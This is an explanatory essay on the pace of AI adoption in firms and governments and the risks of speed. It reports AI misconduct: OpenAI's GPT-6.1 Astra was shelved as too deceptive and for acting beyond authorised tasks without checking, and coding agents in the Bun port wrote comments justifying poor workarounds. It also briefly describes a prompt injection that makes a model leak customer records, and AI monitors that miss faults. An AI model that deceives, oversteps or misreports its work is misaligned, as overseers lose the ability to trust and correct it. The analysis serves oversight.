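| US businesses that used AI in any function in the past two weeks | October 2026 | 24.6% |
| The same, businesses with 250 or more employees (six-survey average) | October 2026 | 40.7% |
| US workers who use generative AI for work | November 2025 | about 41% |
| US businesses in Ramp's records that paid for an AI product that month | September 2026 | 55.9% |
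| Firms in four countries that actively use AI, according to executives | Published February 2026 | 69% |
| McKinsey respondents whose organisation regularly uses AI in at least one function | May–June 2026 | nearly 90% |

Much of the difference comes from firm size. Most US businesses are tiny, and the Census figure gives a two-person shop the same weight as a bank. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, estimates that 18 percent of firms used AI around the end of 2025, or 32 percent when firms are weighted by number of employees. Over a third of McKinsey's respondents worked for organisations with more than $1 billion in revenue.

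Surveys of workers also include people who use a chatbot without their employer's involvement. Ramp's records exclude free tools, but count a company as an AI user even if it pays for only one subscription.

The wording of survey questions also affects measured adoption. Until November 2025 the Census Bureau asked whether a business used AI "in producing goods or services", and then changed this to "any of its business functions". Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, found that the share of large firms answering yes rose from around 12 percent in September 2025 to around 30 percent by February 2026. The new question probably caused most of that increase. Since 19 October 2026 the Bureau has asked about "Super Intelligence or SI" to comply with an executive order, and this change may disrupt the series again.

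None of these figures measures how much of a firm's work depends on AI. The executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues used it for an average of 1.5 hours a week. McKinsey classed 6 percent of respondents to its 2026 survey as high performers. Among the rest, only about a quarter said their organisation had redesigned its workflows around AI. The others had added AI to existing workflows, much as factory owners once attached electric motors to shafts built for steam engines.

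Bengio and colleagues report that over half the population uses AI in some countries, but that the share is probably below 10 percent across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America.

### Effects on factories, pay and jobs

In *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for the J-curve inside individual firms. They combined Census surveys for 2017 and 2021 with other records covering tens of thousands of manufacturing businesses. At first, plants with AI use one standard deviation higher, roughly a typical difference between plants, were 1.33 percent less productive.

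Plants that choose AI may differ from others in many ways, so the researchers also estimated the effect for plants whose use of AI depended on the availability of AI skills. The productivity loss for these plants was about 44 percent. This estimate applies only to them, and it assumes that a shortage of AI skills affects productivity only through AI use. The direction of the effect is therefore more reliable than its size.

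Much of this loss was real, unlike the dip in the worked example. Unfinished goods piled up, and plants cut workers and bought robots. Older plants did worst, and about half of their loss came from abandoning management practices that had worked well.

Businesses that adopted AI early grew faster in later years. Greater AI use was associated with employment growth of 0.8 percent over four years, while the sector as a whole shrank by 1.5 percent. But these results cover only businesses that survived, so the later figures leave out any factory that closed after a failed AI project. The data also end in 2022, so they describe systems such as cameras that spot defective parts and contain almost nothing about chatbots.

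The best evidence on pay and hours comes from Denmark. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2024, covering 11 occupations in which chatbots should help, such as accounting, teaching and software development. They linked the answers to official records of pay and hours, then compared how pay changed for users and similar non-users after ChatGPT's launch. The average effect on earnings and hours was close to zero, and the data rule out an average effect larger than 2 percent.

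One reason is that users saved little time. In an earlier version of the study, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, the average user saved about 3 percent of working time, or roughly an hour in a 37-hour week, and 85 percent of users spent the saved time on other work tasks.

The 2026 version adds evidence that work was changing even though the averages were flat. Where employers promoted chatbots, around 17 percent of users had taken on entirely new tasks, compared with 8 percent elsewhere. Some of these tasks were checks on what the AI had written. Users were also somewhat more likely to have changed occupation, and the pay of those who did grew 12 percentage points faster than other workers' pay. Like US researchers, Humlum and Vestergaard found fewer young people in exposed occupations, but the decline was no steeper at workplaces that encouraged chatbots.

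In a four-country survey by Yotzov and colleagues, nine in ten executives said AI had not affected employment or productivity at their firms over the previous three years. Executives predicted that over the next three years AI would raise productivity by 1.4 percent and cut jobs by 0.7 percent. They may be guessing, since few firms measure AI's contribution separately.

These studies are good evidence that AI use had little overall effect in its first two or three years. They're weaker evidence about the present, because at the end of 2024 most users had AI draft text and answer questions, and agents that could finish a day's programming on their own did not exist.

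### The claim that 95 percent of pilots fail

In August 2025 many newspapers reported that 95 percent of company AI pilots fail. The figure comes from *The GenAI Divide*, a report by NANDA, an MIT group that develops technology for connecting AI agents. The group interviewed people at 52 organisations, collected 153 survey responses from senior leaders at conferences and reviewed about 300 publicly announced projects.

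The report estimates that 60 percent of organisations had looked into AI tools built for a specific task, 20 percent had run a pilot and 5 percent had put one into production with a marked effect on productivity or profit. The 5 percent is a share of all organisations, including the 80 percent that never ran a pilot. Among those that did run one, the failure rate was 75 percent (15 out of 20).

Even that is uncertain, because the respondents were not a random sample and the group relied on what they said about returns instead of company accounts. It also looked for results about six months after the pilot, when a J-curve may still be near its lowest point. About 40 percent of organisations put general chatbots into use, a much higher share than for specialised tools. The report is still useful as a description of how often specialised tools stalled in early 2025, but it can't support a general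 failure rate for AI.

### From a trial to a changed job

A trial of AI can succeed without leading to ordinary use, because ordinary use requires decisions that a trial can avoid. Suppose an insurance company wants AI to answer customers' letters about their claims.

The managers first have to choose a task. Telling claimants how far their claim has progressed is a better start than rejecting claims, because the question comes up often and mistakes are easy to correct. Many firms struggle with this step. McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2026) report in *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America* that the most common barriers in the 2021 survey of US factories were cost and the lack of a suitable use, followed by a shortage of expertise.

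The system then needs data. The insurer may keep claims, payments and correspondence in three databases that identify customers differently, and someone has to connect them. AI agents may be able to do part of this work. The insurer also has to decide which files the system may open, since even its own clerks don't have access to everything.

A security review comes next. A fraudster could send a letter with hidden instructions that trick the model into revealing another customer's records, so testers should try this before customers use the system. According to McKinsey, roughly one organisation in three has no formal process for checking AI systems before using them. These organisations can move faster than their competitors, but they take on more risk.

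Lawyers have to settle who pays for an AI system's mistakes. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after its website chatbot gave him wrong information about discounts for bereaved travellers. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. An insurer that uses AI to write letters should likewise expect to be held responsible for their contents.

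Managers also have to redesign the clerks' jobs. If clerks must approve every letter, their targets have to allow enough time to read each one. Someone must decide which letters the system may send without approval and who can switch it off. McKinsey found that responsibility for AI is often split between departments, so nobody can make these decisions.

Training seems to matter a good deal. In Denmark, about 40 percent of workers whose employers did nothing to promote chatbots had used one at work, but only 7 percent did so daily. Where employers encouraged use, supplied a tool and gave training, those figures were 93 percent and 28 percent. Some of this gap may exist because employers invest more where chatbots are more useful.

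Finally, the insurer has to measure the result. It could give the system to half its teams and compare the two halves on complaints and corrected letters as well as speed. Without this comparison, it won't know whether the clerks are saving time or just passing errors on to customers.

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) followed 5,172 customer support staff at a US software company that was introducing an AI assistant. The assistant suggested replies during online chats, which staff could use, edit or ignore. Because the company introduced it gradually, the researchers could compare staff who had it with those still waiting. Staff with the assistant solved 15 percent more problems per hour. The least experienced gained most, while the quality of the most experienced workers' help fell slightly.

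McDonald's had less success with an AI system that took drive-through orders. It tested the system with IBM at more than 100 US restaurants from 2021 and withdrew it in July 2024. The company published no results, so the exact reason is uncertain, but customers had posted videos of the system entering absurd orders. The system spoke to customers over traffic noise, and no employee checked its answers first. The support company could start with a much less reliable model because its staff filtered out bad suggestions.

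Much of the delay in these steps is therefore useful, because it keeps firms from giving authority to systems they haven't tested. Skipping the security review or the measurement adds to the risk, though time spent connecting three databases offers less protection.

### Why a late government may be a weak overseer

Vaintrob (2025), in *The AI Adoption Gap*, a paper from the research organisation Forethought, argues that governments that adopt AI late will struggle to oversee those who adopted it early. Companies with advanced AI can act faster and in more complicated ways. A financial regulator whose staff read trading records by hand might miss manipulation by thousands of automated traders. Officials who don't understand the technology also have to rely on its makers to explain it, which gives those companies more influence over the rules.

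Vaintrob adds that a constant delay can become a growing gap if AI progress accelerates. McKinsey cites an estimate that the length of task AI can handle has doubled about every four months since 2023, or grown about eightfold a year. At that rate, if a company's system can handle an eight-hour task, the system at an agency a year behind can handle a one-hour task. A year later, the company's system can handle a 64-hour task and the agency's can handle an eight-hour task. The gap has grown from seven hours to 56, though the company's system still handles tasks eight times as long.

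This argument is strongest when the obstacle is too much material to review, such as trading records or reports of AI incidents. It's weaker when an agency lacks legal powers or legislators disagree, because better software solves neither problem. Vaintrob acknowledges that poor judgement and political polarisation also limit what governments do. Nobody has yet measured whether agencies that use more AI are better at regulating the technology.

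Vaintrob attributes slow adoption to scarce technical staff, complicated purchasing, old computer systems, legal requirements and weak incentives. Officials get little reward for trying something new that works, and a lot of blame if it fails.

Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) describes the delays agencies face. Agencies start preparing a budget a year and a half before the money is available, so they have to guess what AI will be able to do by then. A system needs a security assessment before use, and major changes can trigger another. An agency that wants to survey the public about a new service may wait six to nine months for permission. By the time a pilot is ready to expand, much better systems may have replaced the one it tested.

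### The US federal record in 2026

Despite these obstacles, federal use has grown quickly. Brookings reports that agencies listed 710 uses of AI in 2023 and more than 3,600 in 2025. The lists are unreliable, since some agencies included ordinary statistical software and others counted one tool several times. Nearly 60 percent of the uses with a known status were still at the pilot stage or earlier. Five large agencies accounted for over half of the total, and 11 small agencies for 2 percent.

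The Defense Department, which doesn't have to publish such a list, has moved fastest. Its chatbot platform had almost 1.7 million users by July 2026 (Kelley, 2026, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*). An employer that supplies a tool to everyone can evidently spread basic use quickly, in government as in business.

InnovateUS, which trains public employees, surveyed more than 106,000 people before their courses and found that 51 percent had never used generative AI. Of those, 19 percent were unsure whether they were allowed to (Blake, 2026, *51% of Public Workers New to AI, InnovateUS Reports*). People who sign up for an introductory course probably know less about AI than their colleagues, so the share of all public employees who have never used it may be lower. A clear rule on permitted uses would remove some of the uncertainty at almost no cost.

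Safety checks have not kept up with this growth. In 2025 agencies classed 445 uses as high-impact, meaning that AI is the principal basis for a decision with serious consequences. More than 85 percent of those already in operation lacked some of the required information on testing, monitoring or appeals. Agencies may have done some of the tests without recording them, but outsiders cannot check.

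The definition has also become narrower. Until 2025 the stricter rules covered AI that "significantly influenced" an outcome. Brookings matched uses across the two years and found 32 that agencies had moved out of the stricter category, nine of them in law enforcement at the Justice Department. In August 2026 the government's personnel office advised that AI that helps evaluate job applicants probably falls outside the stricter category too, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). The EU, by contrast, treats systems that screen applicants as high-risk.

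The military has a similar imbalance. Its January 2026 strategy prioritises speed, but GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published that October, found that the office responsible for safe use had too few suitable staff, and that the forum where officials are supposed to settle problems had no clear division of roles.

### When governments hurry

Australia's "Robodebt" scheme shows how much harm even a very simple system can do when it is rushed. From 2015 the government used it to find people who had received too much in benefits. The system took a person's yearly income from tax records and spread it evenly over 26 fortnights. Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits. The system would calculate her income as A$1,000 every fortnight, including those in which she earned nothing, and the government would demand money back.

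Officials had previously checked such mismatches themselves. Under the new scheme, recipients had to prove that the calculation was wrong, and the number of cases rose from about 20,000 a year to as many as 20,000 a week. The government stopped relying on averaging in 2019. A court later found that it had unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people. In the Netherlands, tax officials wrongly accused thousands of families of childcare benefit fraud, partly by using a risk-scoring program, and the government resigned over the scandal in 2021.

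Wider use of AI could also weaken oversight, because an agency that runs its daily work on one company's model may hesitate to fine that company or restrict the model. One reader commented online that Vaintrob's *The AI Adoption Gap* says too little about such downsides, including government dependence on AI systems. The paper does list reliance on AI companies as a risk, and it suggests separating the officials who buy AI from those who regulate it.

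She responds to the case for waiting by arguing that delay makes a rushed adoption more likely. After a crisis, a government with no experience of AI might buy powerful systems within weeks and skip the tests. She therefore recommends starting early with low-risk uses, keeping staff who can take over if a system fails, and preparing teams of outside experts for emergencies.

Agencies need people who can tell a sound AI system from a bad one, and the US government has been losing some of them. In 2024 it advertised 318 technical jobs that mentioned AI. Brookings found that it advertised only 160 full-time jobs requiring AI expertise from the start of 2025 to April 2026. Recent hires were the easiest to dismiss in the staff cuts of early 2025, and many of the government's AI specialists had joined less than a year earlier. An agency can buy a chatbot for every employee in a few months, but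 without such specialists it cannot test the system properly or question the company that sells it.

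## Whether AI can speed up its own adoption

An agency that lacks specialists might use an AI system to do some of their work. Earlier technologies couldn't help with their own adoption in this way. Factory owners who switched to electric motors, for example, needed engineers and builders to redesign their factories. A capable AI agent could write the software that connects an insurer's three claims databases, draft the security tests and teach the clerks to use the new system. Copies of the agent could then do the same for other insurers. If most of the delay in adopting AI comes from such work, AI could remove much of that delay, and the decades that electrification took would be a poor guide to how long AI adoption will take.

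According to *Why I think AI take off is relatively slow*, AI will probably spread faster than electricity, which arguably took up to forty years, but new technologies usually take longer to spread than even well-informed observers expect.

### Patel and Amodei

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, dismisses talk of slow diffusion as "cope", a comforting excuse for what AI can't yet do. He argues that companies hire people all the time, even though they can't be sure who will be good and a bad choice is costly. An AI system with a person's abilities would, in his view, be easier to take on than a new employee. It could read a company's files in minutes and share what other copies had learned, and the company could add copies of one it had already vetted. Patel says firms would pay trillions of dollars a year for such a system. They pay far less, so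 he concludes that today's systems can't do most of the work people do.

Patel thinks the main thing AI lacks is the ability to learn on the job. He describes a biologist who has to judge whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looks like one. An AI researcher told her that a model could easily be trained to do that. Patel replies that it isn't worth building a separate training process for each small task in each laboratory when a person can learn the task from a few explanations. He expects it to take another five to ten years for AI to learn on the job as well as people do, and he expects rapid adoption after that.

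The comparison with hiring leaves out the institutions that make hiring quick. Schools and licensing boards have already tested a new nurse, and the law determines who is responsible for her mistakes. Hiring is slower where those arrangements don't carry over. For example, a foreign surgeon who moves to the United States has usually had to repeat years of supervised training. Slow uptake also doesn't prove that a product is inadequate. Many doctors didn't prescribe beta-blockers and many organisations didn't install security patches, even though both worked well.

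Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, responded to Patel in a February 2026 interview, which Patel published as *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. Amodei describes two fast exponentials, one in model capability and a later one in the models' spread through the economy. His evidence for the second is Anthropic's revenue, which grew about tenfold a year, from $100 million in 2023 to between $9 billion and $10 billion in 2025.

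But Amodei also thinks diffusion takes time. Large companies are adopting Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, faster than they usually adopt new technology, but many months later than start-ups. Their lawyers and security staff have to approve it, and their leaders have to justify the spending and plan how thousands of developers will get access. Amodei guessed that AI equivalent to "a country of geniuses in a data center" could arrive within one or two years, and that trillions in revenue might follow a year or two after that, or conceivably five. He points out that it took a year and a half to get COVID-19 vaccines to everyone, and that polio still exists some 50 years after a vaccine became available.

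Amodei has a commercial interest in predicting rapid adoption, but his company's spending reflects the uncertainty. He told Patel that Anthropic would go bankrupt if it bought enough computing power to support $1 trillion in yearly revenue and the growth came a year late. The two also disagree less than their slogans suggest. Amodei agreed that current systems were not yet the "country of geniuses", and Patel accepted that diffusion might cause a slight slowdown.

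### Two large rewrites

Programmers have long avoided rewriting large programs in a new language, because it takes years and users see little benefit. Two such projects in 2026 show how much of that work AI can now do.

Bun, a tool for running and building JavaScript programs, has over 22 million downloads a month. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, used Anthropic's Claude to translate 535,496 lines of code from the language Zig into Rust, which prevents many memory errors. He first spent about three hours working out translation rules with the model, then tried them on three of the 1,448 files. Up to 64 copies of Claude worked on the rest in parallel. For each change, one copy wrote the code and at least two others checked it for faults without seeing the first copy's reasoning.

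The port took 11 days and used about $165,000 worth of AI at list prices. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year. The number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23 within two days of the first full run.

Sumner watched the work for most of the 11 days, corrected the instructions when he saw a recurring mistake, and compared much of the old and new code himself. He also checked that no tests had been skipped. Even so, the port introduced 19 known bugs, all since fixed. One reduced the number of long file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to about 270,000, and some projects exceeded the lower limit. The new version also fixes 128 older bugs.

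Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun, and he had early access to the model. Gergely, who writes as an outsider in *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, thinks other teams could repeat the process with a motivated engineer who knows the program well, an extremely thorough set of tests and a large budget for AI use.

GitHub took a more gradual approach with the software that runs its Copilot agent. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) reports that the new version has over 800,000 lines and took about three and a half months. The project used around $120,000 of AI and roughly three weeks of one engineer's time. That engineer, Stephen Toub, estimates that a whole team would once have needed a year or two. In *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot*, Toub (2026) says that a rewrite of this size was unaffordable before agents.

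The team replaced one component at a time while continuing to release new versions. The work went through 128 sets of changes with human review, according to InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026). Toub's teammates reviewed the work, but no human read all 800,000 lines, according to Jovanović's *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration* (2026). The sets would average over 6,000 lines each.

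In *I shipped Rust I can't write Rust*, Danjou describes a smaller project in which people did read everything. He says the model could have generated his company's new code in a few days, but the project took three weeks to a month because people had to review each change. A faster model would have saved only a few days.

These cases partly support Patel. Sumner says his team would never have attempted the rewrite by hand, but once a model could do it, they finished within two weeks. But rewrites are unusually easy to check, because the old program shows what the new one should do. *Migrating Legacy Like a North Star Engineer* calls it dangerously naive to expect a few engineers with AI to modernise multi-million-line systems in months. It was responding to a Microsoft job advertisement that set a goal of one million lines per engineer per month. Bun's port exceeded that rate, but an old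 tax system could be harder to port because it may have few tests and nobody left who understands it.

Evidence that AI speeds up purchasing or compliance is much weaker. Amodei told Patel that many companies take shortcuts in their usual purchasing process because they find Claude Code so productive. Those companies have decided to do fewer checks, which is different from AI doing the same checks faster.

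### Labour, decisions and waiting

The delays in software, medicine, regulation and firms fall into three groups: work that AI can do, decisions that people must take responsibility for, and waiting for real-world results.

| Process | Labour | Decisions | Waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing software | Confirming flaws, writing and testing fixes | When a hospital can take its database offline | Whether the first machines to get an update crash |
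| Changing medical care | Reviewing trials, drafting guidelines | Whether to fund a drug, whether a patient consents | Whether patients are healthier years later |
| Making rules | Sorting comments, drafting standards | How much risk to accept and who should pay to reduce it | Whether injuries fall |
| Reorganising firms | Connecting databases, training staff | What AI may do without approval | Whether errors and complaints rise |

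AI can help prepare a decision, for example by listing the departments that a database update would affect. But it can't give a patient's consent or take legal responsibility for a mistake. Governments can also block a tool that already works. Gergely reports that US export controls made the model used for Bun temporarily unavailable in 2026.

The time needed to detect a drug's harms isn't always fixed. If a drug causes a serious reaction in one patient per 1,000 each year, researchers would expect to see ten cases in a year among 10,000 patients, or in a month among 120,000. A larger trial can therefore reveal common or immediate harms sooner, but it can't reveal in one month a harm that takes five years to develop.

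Trust takes both decisions and waiting. A hospital has to see how a system performs on its own patients before it can sensibly decide to rely on the system. Replacing equipment is harder to classify, but for now it is mostly waiting. AI can plan the order in which a hospital replaces its scanners, but factories still have to build the new ones and technicians have to install them. Capable robots could turn some of that waiting into labour.

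Amdahl's law shows how much these differences matter. The table below uses invented shares of time for illustration and assumes that the steps happen one after another. In the first speed-up column, AI does the labour ten times faster. In the second, people also let AI make the decisions, again ten times faster.

| Process | Labour | Decisions | Waiting | AI does the labour | AI also decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
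| Rewriting a program | 90% | 5% | 5% | 5.3 times faster | 6.9 times faster |
| Updating a hospital database | 50% | 40% | 10% | 1.8 | 5.3 |
| Introducing a new drug | 30% | 20% | 50% | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| Making a safety rule | 30% | 60% | 10% | 1.4 | 5.3 |

With these shares, an OSHA rule that takes the average 93 months would take 68 months if AI did the labour and 18 if it also made the decisions. Even if AI did the labour instantly, the rule would take 65 months if people still made the decisions. Letting AI make the decisions about a new drug would save much less time, because half the time goes to observing patients.

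Bun's port is a rough check on the table's first row. Sumner merged it into Bun's main code on 14 May 2026, and Claude Code began using it on 17 June, 34 days later. Willison (2026) noted on 19 July, 66 days after the merge, that the new version still had no full public release. If a port written by hand took a year and then needed the same 66 days, AI made the whole process at most 5.6 times faster (431 days against 77), though the translation alone was about 33 times faster (365 days against 11). Some of those 66 days may have gone to other improvements, so the delay is weak evidence of how much checking the port required.

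### The cost of delegating decisions

Decisions take up much of the time in some processes, so organisations that want to move faster will be tempted to let AI make them. This removes a human check just as AI gains more authority. If a hospital uses one AI system to decide whether another may change prescriptions, a flaw in the first could cause it to miss dangerous behaviour in the second.

Using several AI reviewers helps only if they make different mistakes. If each reviewer misses 10 percent of faults, two reviewers whose mistakes are unrelated together miss 1 percent, while two copies of the same model that miss the same faults still miss 10 percent. Sumner gave Bun's reviewers separate contexts so that the reasoning behind the code wouldn't influence them, but they were all Claude. Sumner himself noticed that agents were writing long comments to justify poor workarounds, and then told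 the reviewers to reject them.

Mistakes can also spread further. When an official misreads a rule, the damage usually stays within one office. If hundreds of agencies use the same model to approve benefits claims, one misreading could affect all of them on the same day. Australia's Robodebt scheme similarly repeated a single error.

Keeping a person nominally in charge doesn't solve the problem. A clerk who has to approve 400 AI-written letters in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each. She may start approving them without reading them, and the company will still record that a human checked every letter. Over time, staff may also lose the skill to make the decisions themselves, which would make it harder to withdraw the AI's authority after a failure.

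A safer arrangement is for people to set the limits and let AI act within them. In a staged software rollout, engineers can decide in advance how many crashes should stop an update, and a program can apply that rule within seconds. This works best when mistakes show up quickly and are easy to reverse. It works badly for a rule on workplace risk, where people disagree about what the limit should be.

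### What would count as evidence by 2028

The most useful test of Patel's argument would be an AI system that learns on the job as well as a person does. Patel asked Amodei when an AI video editor with six months' experience of his show would be as good as a human editor with the same experience. Amodei roughly guessed one to three years, or early 2029 at the latest. If such systems appear by 2028 and ordinary firms quickly put them to work, Patel will have been right that the capability was missing. If firms still take years to adopt them, institutions will have been the larger obstacle, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect. If the systems don't appear, slow adoption will be consistent with both views.

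Sarma and colleagues suggest that planners should reconsider longer timelines if they see signs such as AI completing software projects of several weeks on its own or automating more than half of AI research. Bun's port nearly meets the first, though Sumner supervised it closely. But these are signs of capability, and a test of adoption has to measure how AI is used outside the laboratory.

Revenue is a weak test of whether AI is diffusing slowly. Threefold yearly growth would take Anthropic's revenue from about $10 billion at the start of 2026 to $90 billion two years later, and tenfold growth would take it to $1 trillion. Revenue of $1 trillion would be hard to reconcile with slow diffusion, but $90 billion would fit several views, since Patel himself expects models to earn hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030 without having automated all office work. Revenue also includes money customers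 spend on failed projects.

Harder cases than Bun would give better evidence that AI can remove delays. For example, a bank or tax agency might replace a poorly documented system within months and run the new one for a year without serious failures. Organisations might fully patch most known-exploited flaws, compared with 26 percent in Verizon's data for 2025, without causing more outages. Large hospitals might put systems into routine use within weeks of buying them, while still testing each one on their own patients.

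The case for expecting long delays would be stronger if AI wrote most fixes, contracts and draft rules by 2028 but installation, approval and legislation took as long as they do now. Researchers would also need to record which checks each organisation kept, because dropping checks also saves time.

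## Dangers that do not wait for adoption

Installation, approval and legislation slow the adoption of AI in hospitals and government agencies. They do much less to slow a criminal group that downloads an AI model, or a laboratory that runs a new model on its own computers. Either could cause serious harm while most organisations are still deciding how to use AI. Some of these dangers have no known remedy, so institutions could not protect people from them just by moving faster.

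### A few users are enough

Suppose a hospital and a criminal gang both want to use AI agents to find flaws in hospital networks. The hospital has to buy the agent, check what it might do to patients' records, decide who pays if it crashes a system, and train the staff. The gang can start the same afternoon because it doesn't mind if the agent damages the networks it searches.

The gang can also use a much less reliable agent than a hospital would accept. A hospital wouldn't buy a tool that works 5 percent of the time. But if the gang tries it on 100 hospitals, and each attempt has an independent 5 percent chance of success, the chance of at least one break-in is 1 − 0.95^100, or 99.4 percent. Poor reliability is therefore a weaker barrier to attacks on hospitals than to hospitals' own use of AI. It gives more protection when a failed attempt puts the attacker at risk, for example by alerting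 the police.

Overall adoption is a poor guide to the danger of misuse. If a million people use a model and 20 of them want to do serious harm, those 20 will probably keep using it even if half the others lose interest.

Attackers still need skill, money and access. An agent can write attack code, but someone has to choose the victims, avoid detection and launder the ransom. Biological weapons require more than cyberattacks do. techUK, a British industry association, summarised the first trends report from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. The summary describes models with more than PhD-level knowledge of chemistry and biology, and agents that can help with or automate parts of biological design. But a group that wanted to make a pathogen would still need materials, equipment and people with laboratory skills. Suppliers or police might notice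 its attempts to get them.

Money is a smaller obstacle for organised criminals. By mid-August, the median OpenAI researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at list prices, according to *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, September 2026). At that rate, a gang would spend about $18,000 a month, which a single ransom could cover.

Access is the limit AI companies control most directly. They can refuse dangerous requests, close accounts and reserve their strongest models for approved users. But they can't do this with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. AISI found that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, did about as well on cyber tasks as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap was six to ten months. An attacker who can't use a closed model may have to wait only about half a year for an open one of similar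 ability. Some organisations take longer than that to patch flaws that attackers are already exploiting.

Faster uptake of defences would help against many of these cyberattacks. Attackers already exploit some flaws within days of disclosure, so a hospital that patches sooner or divides up its network is safer whatever AI model the attackers use. Because attackers move this fast, there is more reason to adopt protections quickly, and slow diffusion of AI is less likely to give society time to prepare. Faster uptake would help less at first against a new pathogen, because a vaccine would have to be developed before hospitals could give it to patients.

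### AI inside the laboratories

An AI company can use its own model for months before customers see it. The company doesn't have to negotiate a purchase, and its engineers already know the system. Before June 2026, OpenAI's agents ran for less total time than its research staff worked. By mid-August, they ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every human workday. Agents had become so good at solving technical problems that one team stopped holding its help sessions for researchers.

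In November OpenAI published a second report under the same main title, *Research acceleration* (2026). EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main figures. In October agents completed, without human help, an estimated 46 percent of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13 to 35 percent. Success rates also varied by type of work, with 79 percent for monitoring training runs but only 25 percent for writing the code that runs finished models.

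If checking took no time and researchers did all the failed tasks themselves, their share of the two-to-four-hour work would have fallen from 77 to 54 percent. The same people could then complete about 1.4 times as many of those tasks as in March. The real gain is probably smaller, because checking does take time and failed attempts can waste time. Researchers also choose which tasks to hand over. In the September report, an AI classifier judged whether each task had succeeded, and OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain.

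Heavy use is also expensive. Agents cost some researchers up to $23,000 a day, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026).

Agents can help researchers find better training methods, those methods produce a more capable model, and that model powers better agents. This cycle can continue without any hospital or bank adopting AI. Customers help pay for the chips, but investors can provide the money before customers do.

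People call this process recursive self-improvement, though they disagree about how much of the research AI must do before the term applies. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, work out when it would keep accelerating without any more researchers or chips. In simplified notation, their condition is

a + b × c > 1

Each letter is an elasticity, the percentage change in one thing when another rises by 1 percent.

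- a is the change in the amount of improvement researchers make each month when existing training methods are 1 percent better.
- b is the change in that monthly improvement when AI is 1 percent more capable.
- c is the change in AI's capability when training methods are 1 percent better.

If the total is exactly one, methods improve by a constant percentage each month. That percentage shrinks over time if the total is below one and keeps growing if it is above one. In most industries a is well below one, because ideas become harder to find. If a is 0.4, b is 0.5 and c is 0.8, the total is 0.8, and progress gradually slows unless the company adds people or chips. If better agents raised b to 0.9, the total would be 1.12 and progress would speed up by itself. The acceleration might not last, since a shortage of chips, data or human judgement could lower b or c again.

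Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimated how close AI research is to self-sustaining acceleration. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. By their calculation, acceleration would sustain itself if each extra point on the index raised the productivity of AI research by at least 15 percent. Since the launch of coding agents, the gain has been about 9 percent per point, which is below that threshold but has been rising.

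A cycle below that threshold can still make research faster while companies keep buying chips. *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement* (invertedpassion, 2026) describes a November assessment by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR found that the rate of progress in Anthropic's AI research had roughly doubled since October 2025, and attributed most of the increase to the company's own use of AI. The published version leaves out important data that Anthropic would not let METR share. Anthropic was also about to go public, so it had a reason to welcome signs of rapid progress.

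Institutions might not notice such an acceleration until late. Cunningham and colleagues allow that AI might improve quickly at AI research but not at most other work. Hospitals and banks would then see little change in the products they use, and a regulator who watched only those products would underestimate the AI inside the laboratories. If the laboratories later used the faster research to improve other abilities, officials might have much less time to respond than the earlier pace had suggested.

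Faster adoption by businesses wouldn't control this cycle, and the extra revenue could speed it up. To respond in time, a government needs to know what happens inside the laboratories and have staff who can interpret it. OpenAI says the law should require companies to publicly track their progress toward self-improving AI. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that in September the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also called for mandatory safety rules and a voluntary slowdown.

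### GPT-6.1 Astra and the doubts of staff

OpenAI planned to put a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, into ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex in October 2026, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). On 28 September the company confirmed that it had cancelled the release. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model was too deceptive and went beyond what people had asked it to do without checking with them (Ray, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*, 2026). The model did worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, one on staying within its authorised tasks and one on reporting its own actions (Kanchwala, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, 2026).

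OpenAI lacked a training method that would reliably make a more capable model at least as honest as the last one. Slow uptake of safety tests wasn't the problem, because the company had suitable tests, ran them and acted on the results. If OpenAI had released the model, quicker adoption by customers would only have put more people at risk.

In November OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, which suggests that the company could correct the faults, or at least reduce them enough to meet its own standards, within about two months. But a model that passes the tests may still misbehave in ways they don't detect.

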